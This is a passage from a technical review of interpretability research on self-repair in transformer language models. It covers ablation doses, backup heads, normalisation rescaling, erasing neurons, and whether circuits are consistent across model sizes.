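In the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, the responding directions that the team compared recovered roughly 6 to 11% of the score lost to the intervention. In the same models before instruction tuning, they recovered 11 to 27%. The response therefore exists before instruction tuning, but these directions explain only a small part of why the correct verdict survives.

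### Zero, mean and resample ablation deliver different doses

The dose formula, $\lambda = 2(m-v)/\Delta$, also explains why two studies can ablate the same component and report different amounts of repair. The researcher controls only the replacement value $v$, while the midpoint $m$ and the difference $\Delta$ between the two activations vary from pair to pair.

In one invented pair, a neuron's activation is 7 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. In a second invented pair, it is 5.2 and 4.8. Both pairs have a midpoint of 5. If the neuron's average over the whole dataset is 4, the doses on the true statements are as follows.

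| Replacement | Activations 7 and 3 | Activations 5.2 and 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −2.5 | −25 |
| Dataset mean (4) | −0.5 | −5 |
| Donor with activation 7 | +1 | +10 |
| Donor with activation 3 | −1 | −10 |

Zero ablation gives a dose of $2m/\Delta$, where $m$ is the neuron's usual activation and $\Delta$ is the difference in activation that carries the signal. A neuron that is always strongly active, and only slightly more active on true statements, therefore receives a very large dose.

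Mean ablation works better on average, because the mean over a balanced dataset lies near the typical midpoint. This doesn't hold for every pair, because a small offset from the midpoint becomes a large dose when the two activations are close together, as in the second column.

In resample ablation, the donor prompt determines how much the signal changes. In the first pair, a donor with activation 7 changes nothing, and one with activation 3 inverts the signal. McGrath and colleagues averaged over several donors, but the average size of the change is still unknown.

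Under the law, moving from the intact model to dose $\lambda$ raises a counterweight's contribution by $|\gamma_r|(1-\lambda)$. The same counterweight therefore appears to repair twice as much at dose −1 as at dose 0, although its connection to the core is unchanged. Two models could likewise differ in measured repair because they received different doses.

### Were the backups dormant?

Ahmad and colleagues also tested their law on the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. They conclude that the backup behaviour Wang and colleagues reported occurs when a coupling already active in the intact model is released.

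*Conditional Co-Ablation* describes the same circuit differently, with a dormant backup that becomes active when the primary heads are removed. It supports this with a proof that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can get the same value on any score based on each component's own behaviour in the intact model, yet differ once the primary heads are gone.

These positions conflict less than the wording suggests, because a component's level is distinct from its slope. A backup with a constant of 1 and a slope of −1 contributes nothing at dose +1, so ablating it in the intact model has no effect, and in that sense it is dormant. At dose 0 it contributes 1. But it would have contributed 0.1 at dose 0.9, so it was already coupled to the name movers in the intact model. Slightly weakening the name movers would reveal this coupling, but the scores covered by the proof don't include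 such information about pairs of components.

The word "counterweight" also covers more than suppression, because it describes any component with a negative slope, including one that contributes nothing in the intact model and supports the answer later. The seven counterweight heads in GPT-2 small may therefore not all have opposed "Mary".

If the backups were a reserve that switched on once failure passed a threshold, weakening the name movers a little should barely change the backups' output, and a jump should come later. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that as the primary heads' outputs were scaled down in stages, the norm of the backups' output (the length of the vector they write) rose from 1.000 to 1.038, 1.077, 1.114 and 1.150. The backups responded at the first stage, and the increases of 0.038, 0.039, 0.037 and 0.036 show no later jump. For equal steps in the primary heads' signal,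 the rise is almost exactly linear.

However, the norm is an indirect measure, because it captures how much the backups write but not whether their output favours "Mary", "John" or something unrelated. The norm rises by only 15%, while the backups' direct contribution nearly triples after full removal of the name movers. The backups therefore probably change mostly what they write, rather than how much. Their output in the intact model was already 87% as large as at the last stage, even if it did little for the answer.

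In the same work, removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate removals. Recruitment of a reserve would produce this result, but a standing negative slope would too, because the backups contribute more when the name movers are weak, and removing them then does more damage.

The gradual rise in norm and the connections that *Copy Suppression* found in the weights both favour a standing coupling for at least some of the heads. The three reachable heads that did not follow the law are still unexplained. Their response may be curved, abrupt or almost absent.

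### How far the dose law reaches

The detailed evidence for the law comes from one task, a true-or-false judgement read at a single answer position. The Mary-and-John result adds a second task, but it is also a single-token choice between two answers. The experiments do not test whether a model writing several paragraphs could compensate for a weakened signal over many tokens.

Ahmad and colleagues selected directions whose output vectors strongly promote or suppress words such as "true", "false", "fake" and "genuine". Their test therefore excluded any component that affects the verdict without promoting or suppressing recognisable words. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays describes only this selection and is weak evidence of how much of a whole model counteracts its own answer.

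The team verified the linear law only between doses +1 and −1, where the core's activations stay within natural values. Beyond full inversion, the responses flatten out. The law is meant to explain ablation experiments, but zero ablation often falls well outside the verified range, as does mean ablation for some pairs. For those interventions, the dose scale still shows that the damage was larger than intended, but the linear law cannot predict how much of it the counterweights will restore.

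## Normalisation and erasing neurons on ordinary text

Most of the evidence so far comes from prompts that researchers chose because a single behaviour decides the answer, which leaves open whether compensation also occurs on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda ablated one attention head at a time on ordinary text and found that it does. Some of the repair they found needs no response from any head or MLP layer.

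### Single heads on a million tokens

They took their text from the Pile, the large mixed dataset used to train the Pythia models. They used a million tokens for the Pythia and GPT-2 models and fewer for others, such as Llama-7B. For each token, they replaced one head's output with its output on unrelated text (resample ablation), then compared how far the correct next token's logit fell with the head's original direct effect.

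For many heads in Pythia-1B, the logit fell by less than the head's direct effect. The same was true in the other model families and sizes, mainly for heads in later layers.

Each head matters on few tokens, so an average over all tokens is mostly noise. Rushing and Nanda therefore kept, for each head, only the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest (20,000 out of a million). Their figures describe each head where it is most useful and may not hold for a typical token.

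Even on these tokens the repair was partial, and its size varied greatly between heads and between tokens for the same head. In Pythia-410M, the team plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of four heads. Two of the heads showed clear repair on average, but the amount ranged from negligible on some tokens to more than the head's direct effect on others, where ablating the head raised the correct token's logit. Another head had large direct effects that showed no clear relation to the change in the logit, which may mean that the model compensated for nearly all of the head's loss.

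The team had suspected that the results of McGrath and colleagues' experiments were scattered because removing whole layers is a drastic intervention, but removing single heads also gave noisy results. A rule such as "the model restores 70% of what a late head contributed" therefore fails for individual heads, even if 70% is a fair average for some set of layers.

### How rescaling restores a logit

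Pythia-1B partly compensated even for the removal of heads in its last layer. This is odd because the attention heads and MLP in each Pythia layer run in parallel on the same input, so no head or MLP reads the output of a last-layer head. Only the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a scale proportional to its length, could produce the compensation.

Let $r$ be the final residual stream, $S$ its scale and $u$ the unembedding vector of the correct token. Leaving constant terms aside, the logit is $r \cdot u / S$. Ablating a last-layer head changes the stream by $\Delta h$ and the scale to $S'$, so the new logit is

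$$\frac{(r + \Delta h)\cdot u}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\frac{r \cdot u}{S} + \frac{\Delta h \cdot u}{S}\right).$$

The first term in the brackets is the original logit. The second is the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the original scale. Subtracting the original logit gives

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

If the ablation reduces the norm of the residual stream, $S'$ is smaller than $S$, so the ratio $S/S'$ is above one and the model amplifies everything that remains in the stream.

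Suppose that the ratio is 1.02, the correct token's logit is 10 and the head's direct effect is 1. Removing the head changes the logit by $0.02 \times 10 - 1.02 \times 1 = -0.82$ instead of $-1$, so rescaling repairs 18% of the direct effect. A 2% change in length has this large an effect because it rescales the entire logit, and the head supplied only a tenth of that logit.

With a direct effect of 0.1, the logit changes by $0.2 - 0.102$, or about +0.10, so it rises even though the removed head supported the right token. Rescaling alone can therefore cause overshoot whenever the head's contribution is small compared with the whole logit.

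This kind of repair can't change the order of the remaining logits, because rescaling multiplies them all by the same factor. If removing a last-layer head left "Mary" slightly ahead of "John", rescaling would widen Mary's lead, but it would also widen John's lead if the removal had put "John" ahead.

### Why removing a head shrinks the stream

Write the stream as $r = h + q$, where $h$ is the head's output and $q$ is everything else. Removing $h$ changes the squared length of the stream by

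$$-\lVert h \rVert^2 - 2\,h \cdot q.$$

This is negative unless the head points strongly against the rest of the stream, which it usually doesn't. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the outputs of different components tend to be correlated, especially on the tokens they selected. When a head strongly boosts the right token, other components probably boost it too.

Replacing the head's output with another vector adds some length back to the stream. If the replacement is about as long as the original but unrelated to the rest of the stream, the $\lVert h \rVert^2$ term roughly cancels and only the loss of alignment, $-2\,h \cdot q$, remains. Resampling should therefore shrink the stream less reliably than writing zeros. Using the head's average output should have an effect between the two, because outputs that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged.

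The measurements fit this ordering. Rushing and Nanda computed $S/S'$ for one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The ratio was above one on 90.66% of these tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. They chose this head because it shows the effect well, so these percentages are not typical. For one last-layer head in GPT-2 small, all three ablations changed the scale by similar amounts.

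Zero ablation can be misleading here. For another last-layer head in Pythia-160M, replacing the head's output with zeros sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token. Anyone looking only at the logit would conclude that the head was harmful.

### What the 30% estimate means

For heads in earlier layers, both rescaling and the responses of later components contribute to self-repair. Rushing and Nanda added up the changes in direct effect of all later heads and MLP layers, and attributed the rest of the repair to the final normalisation. They report that normalisation accounts for perhaps 30%. They describe this as a share of self-repair in the paper's introduction and discussion, but calculate it by dividing the repair from normalisation by the head's direct effect.

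The fraction of a head's direct effect that normalisation restores can differ a lot from normalisation's share of the total repair. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 1 and the model restores 0.6 of it, half of that through rescaling. Normalisation then restores 30% of the direct effect and accounts for 50% of the repair.

The calculation also caps each token's percentage between 0 and 100 before averaging, because extreme raw values would otherwise dominate the average. Three tokens with raw values of 0%, 0% and 250% would average 33% after capping. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that their 30% could arise in a similar way, with rescaling restoring more than the entire direct effect on about 30% of tokens. They treat the number as a sign that the effect exists and is substantial, but warn against reading it as a precise estimate.

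### Two later checks

Ahmad and colleagues considered whether rescaling could explain their results, in which neurons that opposed the correct verdict did so less when the core signal weakened. Rescaling alone would multiply every neuron's contribution by the same positive number. A neuron that contributed −1.42 might move to −1.3 or −1.5, but it could not start to support the verdict.

The team measured the ratio $S/S'$ on 50 pairs of statements in each of three models. On true statements, the suppressing neuron in Gemma's layer 38 contributed −1.42 in the intact model, and its contribution rose by 1.89 when the team inverted the core's signal. The ratio was 0.997, so rescaling could explain a rise of $(0.997 - 1) \times (-1.42)$, or about 0.004, which is 0.2% of the observed rise. Across the three audited neurons, the largest share that rescaling could explain was 4.5%, in an intervention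 well past full inversion. In half of the twelve comparisons, rescaling would have moved the neuron's contribution in the direction opposite to the observed change.

This may not contradict the 30% estimate, because the interventions were different. Ahmad and colleagues did not delete anything, and their stronger doses made the core neurons write more than before. This can make the stream grow, and in some cases it did. The researchers say their audit does not apply to ablations that delete a component.

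The two studies also measured different quantities, which would matter even if the interventions had been identical. Rescaling multiplies whatever it acts on, so it changes one neuron's contribution little but can change the whole output a lot. In Gemma's results on false statements, the ratio was 1.08. Rescaling alone would have strengthened the layer-38 neuron's opposition by 0.06, but the neuron's contribution actually rose by 1.33. The same ratio applied to the model's overall lead for the correct verdict, which was 2.80 after the intervention. Dividing by 1.08 gives about 2.6, so rescaling added roughly 0.2 logits to the output while explaining none of the neuron's response.

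The second check comes from *Conditional Co-Ablation*, which ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by how much their importance grows when the name movers are removed. Rescaling can make any surviving head look more important, so it might have inflated these increases. The researchers therefore repeated the test with the scale of every normalisation step held at its value in the intact model. The ranking's ability to separate the documented backups from other heads improved from 0.941 to 0.983, where 1 is perfect. The backups kept 81% of their growth in importance, while the average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to below zero.

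These results don't establish that normalisation supplied the missing 19%. The growth score is based on the squared size of a change across the whole vocabulary, so it can't be converted into a share of restored logits. The researchers also froze the normalisation inside every layer, which changes the input to the later heads. Their result shows that rescaling did not create the backup signal, but not how much of the output rescaling restored.

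Gupta and colleagues' breakdown for GPT-2 XL comes closest to a share of repair. About 0.14 of the 0.97 restored logits came from normalisation.

| Study | Intervention | Quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Resampling one head | Repair from rescaling as a share of the head's direct effect, capped per token | About 30% |
| Gupta and colleagues | Zeroing ten retrieval heads | Rescaling's share of total repair | About 14% |
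| Ahmad and colleagues | Moving core neurons towards or past their opposite values | Rescaling's share of the change in one neuron's contribution | At most 4.5% |
| *Conditional Co-Ablation* | Zeroing three name movers | Separation of backups from other heads, before and after freezing normalisation | 0.941 to 0.983 |

These results are compatible, because rescaling can restore a noticeable part of the output after a deletion while explaining very little of why particular heads and neurons behave differently.

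### Erasing neurons

The rest of the repair comes from heads and MLP layers whose contributions change. Some of this happens because the erasure that McGrath and colleagues found in late MLP layers weakens when an earlier component stops promoting the token. Rushing and Nanda call this weakening anti-erasure and looked for it in single neurons.

A neuron that lowers the correct token's logit counts as erasing a head's output only if it responds to that head. If an earlier component drove the head and the neuron independently, the neuron would still lower the logit after the head was removed, so there would be no repair.

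They tested this on a head in Pythia-160M that sits just before the last MLP layer. They selected the 2% of tokens on which that MLP layer repaired most, and found the neuron that contributed most to the repair on each one. On most of these tokens, the neuron lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The MLP layer as a whole usually raised the correct token's logit both before and after the ablation. Researchers who measured only whole layers would have seen the layer raise that logit more after the ablation, and might have called it a backup.

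A few neurons account for much of this repair. The team compared four models whose last MLP layers have between 3,072 and 11,008 neurons. In Llama-7B, for more than 40% of the selected tokens, the neuron that repaired most made up for at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect. The team also observed that a few top neurons together often provided nearly all of the layer's repair, but they gave no summary figure for this.

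Many of the other neurons also changed. The team estimates that about 60% of the neurons in the layer barely changed, while the other 40% changed by small amounts that largely cancelled out. In Pythia-410M, the top 1,000 of 4,096 neurons accounted for only about half of all the change, counting both increases and decreases. Because of this cancellation, the top few neurons can add up to more than 100% of the layer's net repair. We should also expect some large values at the top of the list when sorting thousands of neurons by how much they happened to repair.

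Erasure doesn't explain all of the top repairing neurons either. In three of the models, most of them had opposed the correct token beforehand, but in Llama-7B typically only the first one had done so.

The neurons also change from prompt to prompt. For the Pythia-160M head, no neuron ranked among the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the selected tokens. Rushing and Nanda suggest that different neurons may suppress different groups of related tokens. If so, a list of erasing neurons compiled on one task would be of little use on another, and it is less surprising that repair varies between tokens.

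### Repair as a by-product

Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models repair themselves intentionally. The normalisation result made them doubt this, since rescaling happens whether or not anything is missing. They warn that other forms of repair may also be side effects of putting a model into an internal state that no real input would produce.

Their iterative inference hypothesis is a more general explanation of this type. It proposes that later heads make up for whatever an ablated head no longer contributes. The idea draws on earlier research on residual networks, and it fits the observation that a transformer's prediction forms gradually over many layers and is often still fairly accurate without the last one. Erasing neurons also fit the hypothesis if they correct for tokens that earlier layers have promoted too strongly.

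The hypothesis requires a signal that later heads can detect when a task is done. To look for one, the team added a head's output to that same head's input and ran the model again. In GPT-2 medium, head 21.1 then contributed less to the correct token, and the drop grew as they scaled up the added output. They call such heads self-repressing. One interpretation is that the head's output includes a marker that the task is complete, which would also keep later heads inactive.

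The experiment supports iterative inference only weakly. Heads read a normalised stream, so adding a large vector shrinks everything else in it, which might explain part of the drop. Other heads contributed more after reading their own output, which a completion marker would not explain. Previous-token and induction heads also appear not to be repaired. Iterative inference is therefore plausible for some heads, but the evidence leaves doubt that it describes the whole model.

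### Recovery from corrupted inputs

Language models also cope with damage to their inputs, such as missing or misspelled words. If the two abilities have a common cause, input damage might help explain why models compensate for ablation. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained two small models without MLP layers to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. Although all the training sequences were clean, the models could often predict the right number after the researchers corrupted some of the earlier ones.

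To see where recovery happened, the researchers replaced activations from the corrupted run with those from the clean run, one position at a time. In the first layer of the larger, ten-layer model, the replacement had about 20 times as much effect at corrupted positions as at clean ones. By the fourth or fifth layer, it had more effect at clean positions, and near the last layer almost all of the effect was at the position where the model makes its prediction. Five pretrained language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed a similar shift.

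This shows that tolerance to damage can arise without training on damaged examples, and it makes it more plausible that models compensate for damage as a by-product. For a later layer, a missing head is another kind of corrupted input, and a layer that combines evidence from many sources might cope with both kinds.

But the sequences contain spare information. A few intact numbers are enough to work out the step in 2, 4, 6, 8, so a model can recover by using the undamaged part of its input, without any spare components. Garg and Beck describe their problem as related to self-repair but distinct from it.

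They combined the two kinds of damage in one experiment, ablating four, six or all eight heads in a single layer while giving the model corrupted sequences. Accuracy, averaged over the choice of layer, stayed close to its previous level. This average could hide one layer that matters a great deal. Accuracy also doesn't show whether later layers responded to the loss or other layers were already contributing enough in parallel. Connecting the two phenomena would require measuring direct effects before and after ablation in these models, and checking whether the components that restore a corrupted input also compensate for a missing head.

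## Whether the primary mechanism stays the same as models grow

The evidence so far shows that compensation is common. The other half of the claim about larger models is that they use the same primary mechanism as smaller ones, and "the same" could mean at least four things.

- **The same algorithm.** The larger model also finds the names, discounts the repeated one and copies the other.
- **The same types of head.** S-inhibition heads, name movers and the other known types carry out those steps.
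- **The same relative depth.** If the name movers sit three quarters of the way through a small model, they sit about three quarters of the way through a large one.
- **The same share of the behaviour.** The heads that researchers can name account for as much of the logit difference as before.

A model can satisfy some of these criteria without the others. It might keep the algorithm but move one step into its MLP layers, or keep every type of head while a new component supplies half of the answer.

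None of the four requires the same individual heads. Even retraining one model can change which heads do a job. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) cites an experiment in which the heads that became induction heads varied across six training runs of a small model, each with a different random seed.

### The same steps in Pythia and GPT-2

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, by Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), provides the broadest evidence for a stable algorithm. They tracked circuits in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. These models share a design and a dataset, so comparing them isolates the effect of size better than comparing models from different families.

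The 70M model never learns the Mary-and-John task. For the models from 160M upwards, the team used path patching to calculate three percentages at successive checkpoints:

1. how much of all heads' direct effect on the logit difference comes from name movers and copy-suppression heads;
2. how much of all heads' effect on the name movers comes from S-inhibition heads;
3. how much of all heads' effect on the S-inhibition heads comes from induction and duplicate-token heads.

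The first was above 70% and the others were generally above 50%. None shifted dramatically during training, although the individual heads involved changed. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion, but the model's performance held up. Tigges and colleagues consider it plausible that self-repair contributed, but did not test this.

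These percentages test the algorithm, the types of head and the share explained, but not depth. They also allow for some change in the mechanism, because heads of no known type could supply almost half of a step. The third percentage has the loosest criterion, since a head qualifies if its induction or duplicate-token score is above average and its attention pattern looks right. The one visible difference between sizes is that the Pythia-160M circuit has no duplicate-token heads, unlike the circuits in larger models.

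In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) repeated Wang and colleagues' procedure on GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. The model preferred the right name on all 1,000 prompts. They found the same chain, from duplicate-token and induction heads through inhibition heads to mover heads.

The team then tested the link between inhibition heads and mover heads on a second task, in which the model read a list of three coloured objects and had to give the colour of one. The model relied on largely the same heads as before (25 of the 32 most important were common to both tasks) but was right only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads spread their attention over all the colours instead of attending mainly to the wrong ones. When the researchers forced three of these heads to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy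 rose to 81.5%. Correcting a negative mover head as well raised it to 93.7%, and the mover heads paid less attention to the wrong colours. This is good evidence for the link in a larger model, because the researchers added a signal instead of removing one, so there was no loss for backup heads to compensate for.

In GPT-2 Large and XL, Merullo and colleagues looked only for heads that affect the logits directly. Mover heads appear to play a part in both models, but the search did not cover the heads that influence them.

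### Why a larger circuit is ambiguous

Tigges and colleagues also measured the size of each circuit, using an automated search. The search scored each connection by using gradients to estimate how much the output would change if that connection carried the wrong signal. It then looked for the smallest set of high-scoring connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance by itself. The number of heads and MLP layers in this set tended to rise with model size. The correlation was 0.72 for both the Mary-and-John task and subject-verb agreement, 0.9 for choosing a year later than a given one, and 0.6 for choosing a pronoun's gender.

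These correlations are less reliable than they look because the Pythia suite has only six sizes in this range. The team also averaged each model's count over all checkpoints, including early ones where the model could not yet do the task. The 70M model has the smallest circuit on the Mary-and-John task, but it never learns the task, so its result isn't evidence of a small working circuit.

If the trend is real, one explanation is redundancy, where several heads contribute the same thing and the model would still succeed with fewer. Tigges and colleagues favour something close to this, saying that more heads take on the same roles in larger models and don't necessarily become more specialised. Counting heads can't establish that, because the count would also rise if the heads divided the work more finely. For example, one name mover might handle names early in the sentence and another might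 handle later ones. Each would then be essential on some prompts, and removing it would mainly hurt performance on those.

The third possibility is that a larger model needs more components to reach the same threshold because each one contributes less. Suppose four heads in a small model each add 1 logit to Mary's lead. Three of them supply 75%, so a circuit that must reach 80% needs all four. If forty heads in a large model each add 0.1, the circuit needs 32. That circuit is eight times as large, even though the heads' combined contribution is still 4 logits and none has become a backup. The count could also grow because gradient estimates rank components less accurately in larger models, so the search must include more of them to reach 80%. Repeating the search at several thresholds would show how much of the growth comes from many small contributors.

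The search is also likely to miss backup heads because it scores components in the intact model. The circuit it finds could therefore grow with model size whether larger models have more backup heads, fewer or none.

### The same type of head with a different effect

In GPT-2 small, the two negative name movers lower the logit of "Mary", the right answer. GPT-2 medium has one active negative mover head, 19.1, which attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's logit. Merullo and colleagues found through path patching that this head was the most important for the logit difference. They suggest that greater scale might let a model direct its copying and suppressing heads at different names.

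The Pythia results count against scale as the explanation. In these models, the smallest of which is about the size of GPT-2 small, copy-suppression heads also help by lowering the wrong name. In GPT-2 XL, which is larger than GPT-2 medium, Gupta and colleagues found that copy-suppression heads reduced the right name's lead. So whether these heads help or hurt varies between models, but doesn't follow their size. This matters for self-repair because removing the name movers can release suppression of "Mary" only if something was already suppressing "Mary".

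Xu goes further and claims that even the type of head that matters most differs between models. Xu compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model that has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion for each token. In each model, Xu selected heads by their attention patterns, mean-ablated them and measured how often the right name was still the top prediction. The table shows the change in this rate in percentage points.

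| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Xu concludes that the primary head type is previous-token in Pythia, S-inhibition in OLMo and name mover in OLMoE. As a control, Xu removed ten random sets of heads from the same layers. This lowered OLMoE's performance by only 0.5 points on average, so its name-mover result stands out. In OLMo, random removals matched to the name movers lowered performance by an average of 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 8.8, so the 17-point loss from removing the name movers is much less distinctive.

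All three models use about a billion parameters per token, so the differences between them come from training data, design or chance, and are not direct evidence about the effect of size. They do show that when a small model from one family differs from a large model from another, scale may not be the cause.

The table also may not show three different mechanisms. Previous-token heads are part of GPT-2 small's circuit too, where they carry out an early step. Breaking an early step can disrupt every later step, so the largest drop doesn't identify the heads that write the answer. The name-mover result for Pythia has a similar problem, since the same test would make GPT-2 small's name movers look unimportant because the model compensates for most of their loss.

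Xu's own data suggest that Pythia compensates for removed heads. Removing the name movers alone raised accuracy by 7 points and removing the S-inhibition heads alone lowered it by 33, but removing both lowered it by 53. With both removed, the logit difference fell from +4.00 to −0.47, so the wrong name had the higher logit on average. Xu describes this as a redundant pathway. Compensation also makes Xu's result easier to reconcile with that of Tigges and colleagues, who found that name movers and copy-suppression heads supply most of the heads' direct effect in Pythia models both smaller and larger than this one. If other heads compensate, a head with a large direct effect can still appear dispensable when removed.

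Xu's selection method may also have grouped different types of heads together. Xu classed a head as S-inhibition if it attended from the final position to the repeated name. GPT-2 medium's head 19.1 would fit that description, but it lowers the repeated name's logit directly, while S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small mainly act through the name movers. Xu describes the OLMo heads as reducing the repeated name's logit, which sounds more like head 19.1.

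### Does GPT-2 small solve the task?

Xu also reports that GPT-2 small doesn't reliably solve the Mary-and-John task. If so, the standard small-model circuit would be a poor starting point for comparing models of different sizes. In Xu's test, the right name was the top prediction on 13% of prompts and had a higher logit than the wrong name on 57%, whereas Wang and colleagues found that the right name had the higher logit on 99.3%.

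The 13% comes from a stricter measure, which requires the right name to rank above every other word, including words such as "the" that can outrank both names. OLMoE, for example, ranked the right name first in 58.6% of cases but above the wrong name in 99.6%.

But the 57% and the 99.3% come from the same measure, so this explanation doesn't reconcile them. Wang and colleagues' average probability of 49% for the right name is also hard to reconcile with a top-prediction rate of 13%. The prompts or the way the two tests ran the model must have differed. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may explain the difference. Xu chose words that are single tokens for the three larger models but does not list GPT-2's tokenizer among those checked. If GPT-2 splits some of the names, the test could score the wrong token. This is a guess, and rerunning both sets of prompts would settle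 it.

GPT-2 small clearly preferred the right name both in Wang and colleagues' experiments and in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, which used different prompts. Pythia-160M, which is about the same size, ended training with performance similar to that of much larger Pythia models. GPT-2 small is therefore a reasonable baseline for larger models, provided that the comparison uses the two names' logits.

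### A task that only the larger model can do

The Mary-and-John task is easy enough for small models, so researchers can compare circuits for it across model sizes. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* studied answering multiple-choice questions by letter, a behaviour that appears only in a large model. The 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time, while the 1B and 7B models in the same family scored 25% and 26%, about chance. The smaller models also failed a version that required no factual knowledge. Because this family has no smaller working circuit for comparison, the study can show that the methods work at 70B but not that a mechanism persisted as the models grew.

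The team recovered the end of the circuit, a group of 32 heads and 13 MLP layers that supplied 80% of the positive direct effect on the answer. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all 45 components with those from a prompt with a different answer, the model mostly gave that other answer. The most interesting of these heads attend to the correct letter and copy it. Less certain evidence suggests that earlier "content gatherer" heads determine which letter these heads copy, by bringing information from the text of the correct option to the final position.

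The study did not explain how the model identifies the correct option, and its account of much of the circuit before the final components remained a hypothesis. Its explanation of the letter-copying heads was only partly successful. The researchers reduced the signals that guide these heads' attention to three dimensions, which seemed to encode an option's place in the list. With the labels A to D, these three dimensions worked as well as the full signals. With random letters, they recovered only a third to a half of the loss, and with numbers, the heads seemed to contribute nothing.

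Merullo and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 medium that bring information about the question to the final position on the coloured-objects task. They called them content gatherers because they resemble the heads of that name in Chinchilla 70B, a model roughly 200 times as large. This is one tentative link between the two sizes, and it suggests that the same type of head might occur in both models. But the models come from different families and do different tasks, so the link rests on similar descriptions rather than a controlled comparison.

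### Relative depth

Dividing each head's layer number, counted from zero, by the number of layers gives a rough comparison of depth in the two GPT-2 circuits. The S-inhibition heads are 58–67% of the way through GPT-2 small and 50–54% of the way through GPT-2 medium. The main name movers are at 75–83% in the small model and 58–79% in the medium one. The S-inhibition heads come first in both models, but both groups start proportionally earlier in the medium model, and its main name movers span a larger share of the layers.

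Depth is easier to compare in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026), which studied six models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" with at least 98% accuracy. The researchers ran a question whose answer was "No", replaced one head's output with what that head produced when the numbers were swapped, and measured how far the logits moved towards "Yes". A score of 1 means the replacement closed the whole gap.

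| Model | Layer of top head | Relative depth | Top score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17 of 28 | 61% | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24 of 36 | 67% | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22 of 36 | 61% | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18 of 28 | 64% | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15 of 32 | 47% | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25 of 42 | 60% | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Within the Qwen family, the top head stays at about the same relative depth over a fourfold range of sizes. Bhardia and colleagues also plotted the residual stream along its two directions of greatest variation. In the Qwen models, "Yes" and "No" questions overlapped before the top head's layer and separated after it, suggesting that the top heads create the signal. In Llama and Gemma, the separation began earlier, at about 41% and 43% of the depth. The researchers conclude that these two models compute the comparison earlier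 and spread it over more components.

The patching scores support that conclusion for Gemma, where no head stands out, but not for Llama. Llama's top head scores 2.6 times as high as the next one, a larger lead than in any of the four Qwen models. The conclusion for Llama therefore depends on the plots, which can miss a signal because two groups that overlap in the two most variable directions may be completely separate in a third. In the two Qwen models with the clearest chains, a head two to four layers earlier also passes relevant information to the top heads, so the computation doesn't begin with them.

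The study suggests that the primary mechanism sits at a similar depth in models within one family, but this pattern doesn't fully hold in other families. Its results don't show whether size contributes to the difference, because the two largest models, Llama and Gemma, also come from other families and are the only ones the study describes as instruction-tuned.

### Which findings rest on ablation

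Compensation can distort a comparison between models only if the rest of the network can respond during the measurement. The studies differ a lot in whether it can.

| Study | Kinds of sameness tested | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues | Algorithm, head types, share | Path patching, with functional tests of each head |
| Merullo and colleagues | Algorithm, head types; depth from head positions | Path patching, attention patterns, forced attention |
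| *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* | Share, within one model | Direct effects, then patching |
| Xu | Head types | Attention patterns to select heads, ablation to judge them |
| Bhardia and colleagues | Depth and concentration in a few heads | Patching a signal in, and plots of activations |

Path patching to the logits holds the other heads fixed, so backup heads cannot compensate, and the first percentage in the Pythia study is close to a direct effect. Self-repair can affect the other two percentages more. To measure how S-inhibition heads affect the answer through the name movers, the researchers insert the altered name movers into a final run, where later heads can compensate. This can reduce both the measured effect of the S-inhibition heads and the total that the researchers divide it by, so the percentage may be roughly right even if both effects are too small.

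The researchers chose the 45 components in Chinchilla based on direct effects, which can be measured without ablation. The individual patching results are harder to interpret. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the researchers could not explain this satisfactorily. They suspected that backup behaviour had distorted some of their other single-component results.

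Bhardia and colleagues add a missing signal to a run instead of removing one, so backup heads are less of a concern. But their method may miss some components that the computation needs, because it finds those that can carry the signal from some point onwards.

Xu's ranking of head types relies entirely on ablation, so it can't show whether the name movers in Pythia 1B contribute little or have effective backups. Measuring their direct effects in the undamaged model would show which is the case.

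## Whether compensation grows with model size

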